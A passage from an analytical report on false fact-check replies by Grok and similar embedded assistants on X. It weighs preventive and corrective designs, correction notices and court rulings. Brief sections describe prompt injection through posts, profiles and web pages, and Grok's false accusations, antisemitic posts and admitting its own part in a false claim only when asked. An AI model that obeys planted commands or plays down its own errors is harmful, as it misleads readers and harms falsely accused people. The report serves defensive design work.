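Corrections can also make people doubt true information. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments by Hoes and colleagues (2024) in which fact-checks and other measures against misinformation reduced belief in false claims but also made factual information seem less credible. Suppose a correction lowers a reader's belief in one false reply by 20 points and their belief in each of the next nine true replies by two points. The loss is 18 points, nearly as much as the gain. The real loss could be much smaller, but the formula does not include it, whatever its size.

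Wack and Warren also cite a 2020 study by Pennycook and colleagues, which found that labelling some false headlines made unlabelled headlines seem more accurate. Similarly, if readers came to expect a note on every false reply from Grok, they might trust the many false replies that never get one.

### How much harm there is to remove

Removing a small share of the harm may not matter much if there is little harm. The median reply in Bobek and colleagues' sample had 44 impressions. If each impression came from a different person, a false reply that convinced one in ten would mislead about four people. A correction that removed 13% of the harm would help the equivalent of about half a person.

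A rough estimate of total weekly views is also modest. If about 3,000 false replies a week got 44 views each, they would get 132,000 views in total. But 44 is the median, and the average is probably higher. In Pfeffer and colleagues' data, posts had a median of seven views after about half an hour but an average of 46.2. If views of Grok's replies were equally uneven, the average would be about 290, and the 3,000 false replies would get about 870,000 views.

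Even this is fewer than the 1.2 million impressions that the average questioned post received in Bobek and colleagues' data. Many people who read a reply that wrongly calls a claim true will already have seen the claim in the post above it, so the reply may add only a little to their belief. Anyone trying to reduce false belief across X may well do better to spend their time correcting misleading posts than correcting Grok's ordinary errors.

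This argument is weaker for accusations against private people, and it doesn't apply to the few replies that spread widely. If one of those replies misled 10,000 people, a correction that removed 13% of the harm would do as much good as changing the minds of about 1,300 of them. The remaining harm would be equivalent to about 8,700 people still being misled.

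## Designs that keep false replies from being posted or spread

Preventing a false reply does more good than correcting it, because most people who read the original never see the correction. But almost any measure that stops an assistant from posting false answers will also stop some true ones. Grok rated as true about half of the posts on which it gave a clear verdict, so withholding its replies would often leave someone doubting an accurate post.

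Some of the possible designs already have field results, while others have only laboratory evidence or none.

| Design | Testing so far |
|---|---|
| Declining to answer when evidence is thin | Audits of chatbots; routine use by AI note writers |
| Curated evidence | Experiments |
| A named source in every answer | In use for AI-written notes, but apparently untested for replies in threads |
| Treating posts and web pages only as material to assess | Little public evidence from threads |
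| Reviewing and publishing changes to instructions | Promised by xAI and partly in use, effect unmeasured |
| Human approval before display | Field results for AI-written notes, apparently none for replies |
| Private answers, or limits on who can ask | In use, effect on false replies unmeasured |

### Declining to answer

An assistant can decline to judge a claim when there isn't enough evidence. In the first hours after an attack, for example, it could reply that no reliable report has named the attacker yet. Grok did something like this with the rumour about the Iranian general, but it rarely does. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok declined to judge only 2.1% of the posts it answered and gave a mixed verdict on another 20.0%.

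Chatbots used to decline to answer more often. NewsGuard tests them on ten false claims from the news, wording each claim as a neutral question, a leading question and an attempt to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025). NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) compares the results for August 2024 and August 2025. The last row of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

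| Response to a false claim | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |

NewsGuard calls this a trade-off that came with web search, because chatbots that could look things up stopped declining to answer and began to rely on bad sources, though they also debunked more claims. If nothing else changed, then of every 31 questions the chatbots had once declined, they now answered 14 correctly and 17 falsely. The share of their answers that were correct fell from 74% in 2024 to 65% in 2025, as one would expect if they had previously declined the harder questions.

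According to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the share of answers that either repeated a false claim or declined to address it fell from 40% in June 2025 to 25% in July. Two months are a weak basis for a trend, because the claims change and the results swing widely. The audits also test only false claims, so they can't show what users lose when an assistant declines to address a true one.

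A more cautious Grok would probably fail to confirm many accurate claims. Wack and Warren used Perplexity's model to check a sample of posts on which Grok had given a mixed verdict, and the model rated 100 of the 167 claims it could resolve as accurate. Some of those posts may still have deserved a mixed verdict because of missing context.

A caveat also has to come early in the answer to be useful. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* counts a false claim as misinformation even if the chatbot adds a caveat. Wack told NPR that caveats are better than nothing, but he doubted that one does much good when it comes after several repetitions of a falsehood.

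Some AI models that write Community Notes already routinely decline to write one. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built a model that searched for evidence and then decided whether to write a note. It skipped 6.9% of the posts it retrieved because the evidence was insufficient, and another 29.0% because people were unlikely to find them misleading. Li and Bakker don't report how many of the skipped posts the model would have got wrong.

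### Curated evidence

Developers can give a model curated evidence, a vetted set of sources such as published fact-checks, instead of letting it search the whole web. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, using 15 models and 6,137 claims that the American fact-checker PolitiFact had rated. Each model had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say it lacked enough information.

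The researchers then repeated the test with a database of about 24,000 summaries of PolitiFact articles. For each claim, the system retrieved the most similar summaries and gave them to the model. The table shows how often some of the models matched PolitiFact's rating with no summaries and with six.

| Model | Without curated evidence | With curated evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model | 20% | 41% |
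| GPT-4o | 27% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash with web search | 29% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model | 31% | 85% |
| o1, a reasoning model | 42% | 87% |
| GPT-4o with web search | 77% | 92% |

The scores in the middle column look worse than they are because choosing "Mostly false" when PolitiFact said "False" counts as an error, though it would hardly mislead anyone. In an earlier study cited in the paper, GPT-3 matched PolitiFact nearly 70% of the time when the only choices were true and false. The models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones would probably do better unaided.

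The scores with curated evidence also overstate how well the models check facts, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the six in 98% of cases, so a model mostly had to recognise it and copy the rating. Since this takes little reasoning, the experiment is weak evidence for DeVerna and colleagues' conclusion that models are limited by their access to information rather than by how they reason about it.

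An embedded assistant should copy a good verdict when someone asks about a claim that fact-checkers have already examined. Ordinary web search was unreliable for this. GPT-4o with search linked to the matching PolitiFact article in 46% of its answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash with search almost never gave any link.

There may be no fact-checks of new claims for an assistant to retrieve. If questions to an assistant followed the same pattern as posts about the election rumours that Wack, Duskin and Hodel studied, a fact-check database would have had a relevant entry in time for only about one in ten questions. The share would be higher for old rumours that recur.

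DeVerna and colleagues also told the models to answer "Not enough information" if none of the summaries was relevant, but the models often chose a rating anyway when the right summary was missing. The study didn't test breaking news, where the right summary would usually be missing. An assistant with a curated database would therefore still need a reliable way to decline to rate claims that the database doesn't cover.

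Someone also has to keep the database up to date and decide what to do when good sources disagree. Many users may dispute the choice of sources. The GPT models with search mostly cited highly credible outlets, but these leaned left, and people who ask Grok for fact-checks are more likely to be Republicans than Democrats.

### A named source in every answer

A platform could require every factual answer to include a link or name a source. Fewer than a third of Grok's answers in Wack and Warren's data did so. The rule would give readers something to check and force the assistant to decline to answer when it found nothing to cite.

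AI-written Community Notes already work roughly this way. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) describe the system they run at SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok and X, in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*. Before an AI writer can submit notes to raters, it has to write 50 test notes, and at least 95% of them must have working links. In the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, all the AI-written notes cited at least one link, compared with 87.8% of notes by people.

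A working link may still lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. For posts with pictures or video, SpaceXAI's own note writer, the Community Writer, has a separate check in which another model compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited pages. If a note says a picture comes from an earlier event, the cited page must contain the same picture. A similar check might have stopped Grok from using general news coverage of the war to authenticate a fake video of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv.

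Raters seem to notice the difference. On posts with both AI and human notes, they credited Li and Bakker's AI notes with good sources 58.2% of the time, compared with 51.2% for human notes. But neither study shows how many errors the sourcing rules prevented, and extra checks would slow down an assistant that now answers in about a minute.

The rule would also have to exclude the assistant's own answers. In Li and Bakker's sample, 2.6% of human-written notes contained links to Grok, so a Community Note could cite one of Grok's errors as evidence.

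### Material to assess, not instructions

Developers can make prompt injection harder by labeling posts, profiles and web pages as quoted material and training the model to ignore any commands inside them, though the model will sometimes follow them anyway.

Labelling is less useful when the person asking the question is causing the trouble. A model that ignores commands in a profile might still repeat the profile's text on request, as Grok may have done in August 2026. To prevent this, the company would also need to check the finished reply and, for example, block accusations of serious crimes when no reliable source supports them, whoever asked for them.

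The assistant also has to judge whether material is trustworthy. NewsGuard found that people spread falsehoods through obscure websites, social media posts and AI-generated content farms, which chatbots then treat as credible. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in answers from Anthropic's Claude when it failed to debunk a false narrative than when it succeeded. That doesn't prove the sources caused the failures, since some narratives may have had few good sources.

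Simple checks could catch some fakes. For example, an assistant could require confirmation from another source before relying on a website as new as the one that made up Edward Crabtree. But the genuine footage from Bondi Beach was just as new, so if Grok ignored everything recent, it would exclude some of the best early evidence as well as the hoaxes.

Li and Bakker's note writer used one model to gather evidence and another to decide what to write, so that people could inspect the evidence. This makes mistakes easier to trace but doesn't fully protect against prompt injection, because the first model could pass planted text to the second.

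### Review of the assistant's instructions

After Grok posted about "white genocide" in unrelated threads in May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

xAI published Grok's prompts, and it published its changes again after the faults of July 2025. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the published text always matches what Grok receives, and they have even less evidence about the other two promises, review and monitoring. When Grok posted antisemitic content two months after those promises, xAI blamed an outdated instruction. Either the review hadn't covered that instruction or it hadn't identified it as dangerous. The posts also stayed up for several hours, which suggests any monitoring was slow.

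Readers can learn only so much from an AI system's instructions, even when a company publishes them faithfully. SpaceXAI has released the full prompts for the Community Writer, which uses two versions of Grok. Miller and colleagues explain that one version needs only a fairly short prompt because it was specially trained to research and write notes. People who read that prompt will learn little about what the training changed.

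Reviewing changes to the assistant's instructions causes relatively little disruption because it doesn't delay individual answers. It would delay urgent fixes, so a company might let staff switch the assistant off immediately but require a second person to approve any new instruction. Review prevents only errors that come from the instructions, so it wouldn't stop the assistant from misreading a photograph.

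### Human approval before display

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI models write Community Notes while only people rate them. X adopted this arrangement when it admitted the first AI writer on 2 September 2025.

X also limits how many notes an AI can submit each day, based on how raters judge its earlier notes. The AI's score is the number of its notes rated helpful minus the number rated unhelpful, divided by its total number of notes. An AI that scores 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one that scores 20% can submit 500. An AI whose notes are rated poorly can therefore submit far fewer, but Grok can keep replying in threads however often it is wrong.

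Two independent studies compared AI notes with human ones and seem to disagree.

| Study | Period | AI notes displayed | Human notes displayed | Human notes compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute | September 2025 to March 2026 | 18.0% | 8.9% | All |
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | 13.1% | 18.0% | Those on the same posts |

The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have flagged, and human notes on those posts also do well. Li and Bakker's AI notes were also at a disadvantage because they usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. The researchers then compared ratings from people who had rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. Most comparisons were ties, but the AI note won 54.4% of the rest. So raters seem to find AI notes at least as acceptable as human ones, but not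 twice as good.

AI notes have since become a large part of the program. According to Indicator, eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. In June, the Community Writer alone wrote 52%. Miller and colleagues report that AI writers have helped raise the number of notes displayed each day by 86% since just before the program began. In June, 42% of posts with displayed notes had only AI-written ones, so many of those posts might otherwise have had no note.

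When users ask Grok whether a post is true, X can now add the post to the largest list that AI writers work from. In June, half of the posts on that list were about three hours old or less when they appeared there. Using Grok questions this way could eventually weaken Bobek and colleagues' earlier finding that the number of questions Grok received about a post didn't predict whether it would get a helpful note.

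Requiring human approval blocks many good notes as well as bad ones. R Street estimates that 7,040 AI notes in its data lacked enough ratings, and that about 6,190 of them would have appeared if enough people had rated them. Raters approved 5,673 AI notes in the same period. If the notes without enough ratings were as good as the others, the shortage of raters blocked slightly more than half of the AI notes that deserved to appear.

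Raters' most common objection to AI notes was that they weren't needed. Li and Bakker found that their model sometimes treated jokes, satire and opinions as factual claims. An assistant that posts replies without human review could make the same mistake.

Raters can also improve a draft. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a version in which an experienced contributor flags a post, an AI drafts a note, and raters suggest changes that the AI can use to revise it. X sets a very high bar for changing a note that raters already find helpful, unless the note proves inaccurate.

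None of these studies had experts check whether the displayed AI notes were true. Agreement among people with different politics suggests that a note is accurate, but they could all miss the same error. The risk grows when a few AI writers produce half the notes, because a weakness in one can affect thousands of drafts.

Approving Grok's replies this way would take a lot of work. Grok and Perplexity's bot together post roughly 31,000 English-language fact-check replies a week. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings to appear, so at the same threshold the replies would need at least 310,000 ratings a week. That is more than a quarter of the 1.2 million ratings a week that all notes received in R Street's data, which contain 33.6 million ratings over about 29 weeks.

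In practice it would take much more, because many replies would need further ratings before people with different views agreed. Raters would also rarely see a typical reply, which gets 44 views. Human approval makes more sense for the few replies that start to spread, or for those that accuse someone of a crime.

### Private answers and limits on who can ask

An assistant could reply privately to the person who asked instead of posting in the thread, as Grok already does for users who choose a private chat. The median audience for an answer would fall from 44 views to one reader, and a false answer could spread further only if that person shared it.

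The asker is still the person most likely to rely on the answer. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, a conversation persuaded more people than a one-line message, so a false answer that leads to a private chat might mislead the asker more than a short public reply would.

Private answers are also harder to correct. Users could challenge Grok's mistakes about Bondi Beach, and researchers could study them, because the answers were public. If Grok had answered privately, fewer people would have read the mistakes, but fewer would have known that Grok was making them.

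X also limits answers to paying subscribers when demand is high. Wack and Warren say this limit wasn't in place in January and February 2026. Demand probably rises during major news events, so the limit may prevent some false replies when Grok is least reliable. But there is no obvious reason for Grok to answer subscribers more accurately, so the limit probably blocks about the same share of true answers as false ones.

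Restricting only users who had repeatedly tried to manipulate the assistant would cut off fewer ordinary users, although the restricted users could open new accounts.

### When restraint is worth the cost

Suppose Grok gives clear verdicts on 100 posts and gets 90 right. Withholding all 100 replies would prevent ten false ones and lose 90 true ones. About half of the lost replies would have confirmed accurate posts, which Community Notes can't do. Withholding them all would be better only if the average false reply did more than nine times as much harm as the average true reply did good.

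By the same reasoning, if a false answer to a question does h times as much harm as a true one does good, the assistant should answer only when its chance of being right is above h/(1 + h). This threshold is 50% for h = 1, 75% for h = 3 and 95% for h = 19. A low threshold might be enough for a question about the date of an old photograph, but even 95% may be too low for a question about which man in a photograph committed a crime.

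An assistant loses far fewer true replies if it declines only risky questions. Suppose 12 of the 100 posts are about breaking news, and Grok gets four of those wrong and six of the other 88. Declining the 12 would prevent four of the ten false replies and lose eight of the 90 true ones. Getting the assistant to recognise risky questions is hard, but a company could start with subjects that are easy to identify, such as an attack in the past few hours.

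Waiting for a vetted answer also leaves many readers without one. The median displayed note appears 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, when perhaps only 21% of the first day's views are still to come. Of 1,000 potential readers, an immediate answer with a one-in-ten chance of error would on average inform 900 and mislead 100, while a vetted answer that was always right would inform 210. The immediate answer is better unless misleading one person does at least about seven times as much harm as informing one does good.

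This comparison favours the vetted answer because it assumes one always arrives. If a vetted answer arrived only 18% of the time, as with the AI-written notes in R Street's data, it would inform 38 people on average, and the immediate answer would be better unless the harm was almost nine times as great. A fast answer with a source is therefore probably worth the risk for most questions about ordinary claims.

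A platform could answer low-risk questions in the thread. It could answer riskier ones privately and state clearly what is uncertain. If many people asked the same risky question, human raters could approve one answer for the platform to post publicly. The person who asked a risky question would get an answer within a minute, while other readers would wait for one that raters had checked. Nobody appears to have tested this combination.

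## Designs that carry corrections to the people who were misled

A company that runs an embedded assistant can change a false reply after posting it, and it may know which accounts were shown the reply. Platforms have used both capabilities against false posts by ordinary users, but none appears to use them routinely for its own assistant's errors.

### Correcting the reply where it stands

The simplest design leaves the assistant's false reply in the thread and attaches a correction to it. People who return to the thread can then learn what was wrong, which they couldn't do if the reply were simply deleted. X and Meta already do this with users' posts through Community Notes. Meta also shows the note on reshares of the post, according to its *Community Notes* page (updated September 2026).

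Facebook's fact-checking program covered false posts with a warning. Rosen (2020), in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, reported that 95% of the time, people who saw a warning on a COVID-19 post did not go on to view the post. But people ignore most posts anyway, and Rosen gave no figure for similar posts without a warning.

A cover suits false accusations better than a note, because a note leaves the accused person's name visible. The company could hide the reply from the public and show "Grok named the wrong man here. Police say he was not present" in its place. Nobody appears to have compared this with deleting the reply or adding an ordinary note.

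X lets contributors put notes on any post, including Grok's replies, though notes on replies seem to be very rare. Meta's rules allow notes on Meta's own posts, so contributors could presumably add them to its assistant's answers on Threads. But most people reading those answers would not see the notes, because Meta shows notes only in the United States, and in July 2026 the assistant's public answers were available only in five other countries. Meta is testing the notes program in two of those countries, Argentina and Mexico, but has not begun publishing notes there.

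X could probably get more notes onto Grok's replies by sending replies that users dispute to its AI note writers, as it can now do with posts that users ask Grok about. Raters would still have to approve each note, so most notes would arrive late or not at all.

### Finding the other replies

To correct the same claim in other threads, a company first has to find it. Platforms already have systems for finding copies of users' posts. X applies a note on an image or video to other posts with matching media, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk may do something right for once*. Meta can add a note to identical or nearly identical posts within the same app if enough contributors agree that it belongs there.

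Matching posts to existing fact-checks can help a few fact-checkers cover many more posts. In March 2020, Facebook used about 4,000 fact-checks to put warnings on about 40 million posts, an average of about 10,000 posts per fact-check.

These systems look for copies, but an assistant usually words each answer differently. The picture that users asked about is a better clue, because it stays the same from thread to thread. But Grok's answer generally contains only text, so a system that looks for the picture in posts would find the question without the answer. To find the answers, the company would have to search its records of what the assistant was responding to.

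It would also need someone to check the results, because an automatic system could easily attach a correction to an accurate reply. "Police say this man was not involved" and "this man was involved", for example, share most of their words.

### Telling people who have moved on

Facebook has the longest record of notifying people about falsehoods. By April 2020 it was already alerting people who had shared a post that a fact-checker later rated false. That month it also began contacting people who had liked, commented on or reacted to harmful COVID-19 claims that it had since removed.

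The first messages directed people to the World Health Organization's page of debunked myths. According to Engadget's *Facebook adds new notifications for COVID-19 misinformation*, critics found them vague because the messages did not plainly tell people they had shared something harmful. In a Fast Company interview quoted by Android Community, a Facebook product manager admitted that there "wasn't a clear link" between the message and the post that had prompted it.

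In December 2020, Facebook replaced the messages with notifications that led to a picture of the removed post and an explanation of how the person had engaged with it and why it was false. An assistant's operator could do the same after deleting a false reply, but only if it had kept a copy.

Facebook never extended the COVID-19 messages to people who had only seen a post. British MPs asked why, since the company measured impressions and time spent on posts. In a letter of 14 May 2020, Facebook (2020) replied that it did not want to draw people's attention to false claims they might not have noticed. It had tested different messages on small groups of users, judging them partly by how many people clicked, but it doesn't appear to have published any test of whether the messages changed what people believed.

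The closest evidence comes from a simulated Facebook feed built by two political scientists, Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood. Avaaz, a campaign group that wanted platforms to "correct the record" with people who had seen falsehoods, commissioned the research and reported that corrections reduced belief in false information by an average of 50%, and by as much as 61%. George Washington University's *Corrections On Facebook News Feed Reduces Misinformation* notes that the simulation did not include the influence of friends. The simulation also showed corrections to people who were already taking part in a study, whereas many people on a real platform would never open the notification.

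X and Meta both send correction notifications, but neither appears to have published a test of how these affect belief. Both companies' notifications miss people who only read a post. Meta's go only to "some people" who reposted it, commented on it or requested a note. Social Media Today pointed out that the chat messages Musk has announced would largely repeat what X already sends.

### What a notice can cost

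Facebook's worry about spreading the claim is reasonable, but it probably doesn't justify withholding notices from all silent readers. Suppose 1,000 accounts had a false reply on screen, 400 people read it and 100 believed it. If half of each group opened a notice, it would reach 50 believers and 300 people who hadn't read the claim. A correction that removed 70% of the false belief would be equivalent to changing 35 minds. To cancel that benefit, the notice would have to mislead about 12% of the 300 people new to the claim, which seems unlikely given how rarely corrections backfire.

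Correcting an accusation against a private person needs more care, because some of those 300 newcomers might remember the name and forget that the accusation was false. The notice could mention only the photograph, not the name. The company could also limit the notice to accounts where the reply was on screen long enough to be read.

Frequent notices might make people doubt the assistant's true answers as well, but most users would get few. The earlier high estimate of 870,000 views of false replies a week comes to about 45 million a year, and X has hundreds of millions of users. Even if every view led to a notice, the average user would get less than one a year. People who read Grok's answers every day would get far more, and their trust matters most. A notice from the assistant itself might reduce trust less than one from X, since Sen and Lee found that a chatbot kept more trust when it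 made its own correction.

The tone of a correction may matter too. Facebook's *Taking Action Against People Who Repeatedly Share Misinformation* (2021) describes a notification that combined the fact-check with a warning that Facebook might show repeat offenders' posts to fewer people. Such a warning makes little sense for someone who believed the platform's own assistant.

Some evidence suggests that public correction can provoke people. SciTechDaily describes an experiment in which researchers replied politely to false political tweets with links to evidence, and the people they corrected then posted less accurate and more toxic content. A private notice to a reader should be less embarrassing, since the reader has not made the claim in public.

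A platform also shouldn't expect corrections to make people more careful in general. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) found no clear fall in people's misleading posts after one of their posts received a note. The number of original posts they wrote each week didn't detectably change either, whether their accounts were verified or unverified, old or new. The case for a notice therefore depends on whether it corrects the particular claim.

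### Reminders and error logs

Reminders prolonged the effect of corrections in *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, but no platform appears to repeat a correction later. A platform could send a reminder after two weeks, or have the assistant mention its earlier error when the same person next asks about the subject. The second method would annoy fewer people but would miss anyone who never asked again.

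A public log of errors would help people who want to check an answer they remember. Meta and X publish partial versions. Meta's *Helpful Community Notes* lists about 50 notes from the previous 24 hours, and X releases its notes data for anyone to analyse. Both cover users' posts in general and leave out false replies that never got a note.

Outside bodies also keep records, such as the AI incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's entry *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026) describes a false claim that Grok made about a German association. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and the monitor can include only incidents that become public. Only the assistant's operator could list every error it had confirmed, with the number of replies and views and the likely cause.

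Few ordinary readers would consult such a log, and it seems no one has tested whether one reduces false belief. It might do more good as a curated source that the assistant could check new answers against. Entries about private people would have to omit their names, or the log would become a permanent list of accusations against them.

### One false name in 200 threads

Suppose an assistant names the wrong man in a photograph of a street fight and repeats the name in 200 threads in one afternoon. At 6 p.m., a user objects and links to a police statement. An employee confirms the error, and the company stops the assistant from naming anyone in that photograph.

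The employee then searches the assistant's past replies for the man's name and finds 230, of which 170 make the false claim and 60 correctly deny it. A search by photograph finds another 25 false replies, which identify him only by his account handle. A search for answers based on the same unreliable web page finds the last five. Reading all 260 replies at 20 seconds each takes just under an hour and a half.

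The company replaces each of the 200 false replies with a correction, then has to decide whom to notify. At the median of 44 views each, the replies had 8,800 views. Suppose these came from 8,000 accounts, 2,500 of which kept a reply on screen long enough to read it, and that only 250 of those readers asked the question, liked the reply or responded to it.

If half the people notified open the message, notifying the 250 reaches 5% of readers, and notifying all 2,500 reaches 50%. Under the earlier estimate's assumptions, notifying all 2,500 would raise the share of harm removed from about 11% to 24%.

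| Step | What the platform must have stored |
|---|---|
| Finding the replies | The text of each reply, with the question, the picture and the web pages it drew on |
| Correcting them | A private copy of the original wording |
| Notifying readers | Which accounts had each reply on screen, and for how long |
| Sending one notice per person | Which accounts have already received it |
| Tracing the cause | The model version and instructions behind each reply |

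The viewing record is the hardest to justify, since it shows what each person has read about politics, health or their neighbours. X displays view counts, but it doesn't need to keep a lasting list of accounts to do that. Deleting the record after 30 days would reduce the privacy risk and still leave time to notify readers of most errors that people catch quickly.

The company still couldn't notify people who read the thread without logging in or who saw a screenshot on another service. On its own platform, it could search for screenshots and alert the users who posted them.

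The company would also have to check that the assistant had stopped giving the false name. If the assistant still gave it once in every 100 answers, a test of 50 questions would miss the error about 60% of the time. The company would need to ask about 300 questions to have a 95% chance of catching it.

### What the law requires

Courts have so far mostly told companies to stop repeating a false claim. On 6 August 2025, Grok wrote in a German-language thread that Campact, a campaign organisation, received a high share of its money from federal funds. Campact denied receiving any state money. On 23 September, LG Hamburg (2025), the regional court in Hamburg, issued an interim order banning xAI from repeating the claim, which xAI had offered nothing to support. The court can fine xAI up to €250,000 for each violation.

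The court held xAI responsible because the company had presented the AI's statements as its own by publishing them on its account. The court also rejected the idea that users would discount a claim because an AI had written it, since Grok described its answers as based on facts. The reply was still online when the court ruled, 48 days after Grok posted it. The order did not require xAI to publish a correction, contact readers or pay damages.

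In a test described in heise online's *LG Hamburg*, Grok correctly answered after the order that taxes did not fund Campact. It mentioned that false information was circulating but acknowledged its own role in spreading it only when asked. People who had read the earlier false answer received no correction. German law allows claims for a retraction, but courts rarely grant them in interim proceedings.

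In May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results (LG München I, 2026). The summaries had wrongly linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. Google argued that it was only presenting other people's information, but the linked pages did not connect the publishers with the companies behind the scams. The court therefore treated the summaries as Google's own statements, so Google could not use the protection that the EU's Digital Services Act gives to services hosting other people's content.

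Google also argued that the false text no longer appeared. The court still saw a risk of repetition, because Google had not made a binding promise backed by a penalty and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the text again. Like the Hamburg order, the judgment banned repetition without ordering a correction or damages. Google's newer summaries did more to correct the record than the judgment did, because they had by then begun to warn users not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company.

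Other German cases concern unfair competition. CMS's *Germany*, a summary of a ruling from May 2026, describes a case in which a consumer group sought an injunction over a company chatbot's false statements about medical specialist titles. The court found the statements unlawful. According to heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, the regional court in Frankfurt has accepted that false AI search answers could justify an injunction under competition law.

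American defamation suits usually seek money. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and the host had suffered no damage. The court also said the host could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction. State rules like this one give people a reason to request a correction before suing, but they don't require the company to notify readers. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta over false statements by its AI, and they settled in August 2025.

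Damage could be easier to prove for an assistant's reply in a public thread than in the *Walters* case, because many people may read the reply and some may believe it. A person suing would still have to show how much of the damage came from the assistant, which would be difficult in a case like Christi Hill's, where users were already spreading her name.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people further rights. The Munich court did not apply it because the publishers were companies, but a man whom an assistant had wrongly named could use it to demand that a company correct or erase inaccurate data about him, and to claim compensation for damage. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb filed a GDPR complaint with Norway's data protection authority after ChatGPT falsely said a man had murdered two of his sons. It asked the authority to order the deletion of the false output and impose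 a fine.

Article 19 of the GDPR comes closest to a duty to tell readers about a correction. A company that corrects or erases personal data must inform each recipient it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. It is unclear whether strangers who read a public reply count as recipients. A platform could also argue that contacting them would take too much effort, though this argument would be weaker if the platform already had records of who viewed the reply and a working notification system.

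The EU's AI Act offers individuals less. The Munich court found that, to the extent that the Act applied at all, it provided only for a complaint to a regulator. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, including X, to assess and reduce their systemic risks. ADVANT Beiten's *AI Briefing February 2026* (2026) reports that the European Commission had opened an investigation into X over such risks from Grok. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover, but the money would not go to the people Grok had misled or falsely accused. The Commission can also make a platform's promised changes binding, and those could include notifying readers of false replies.
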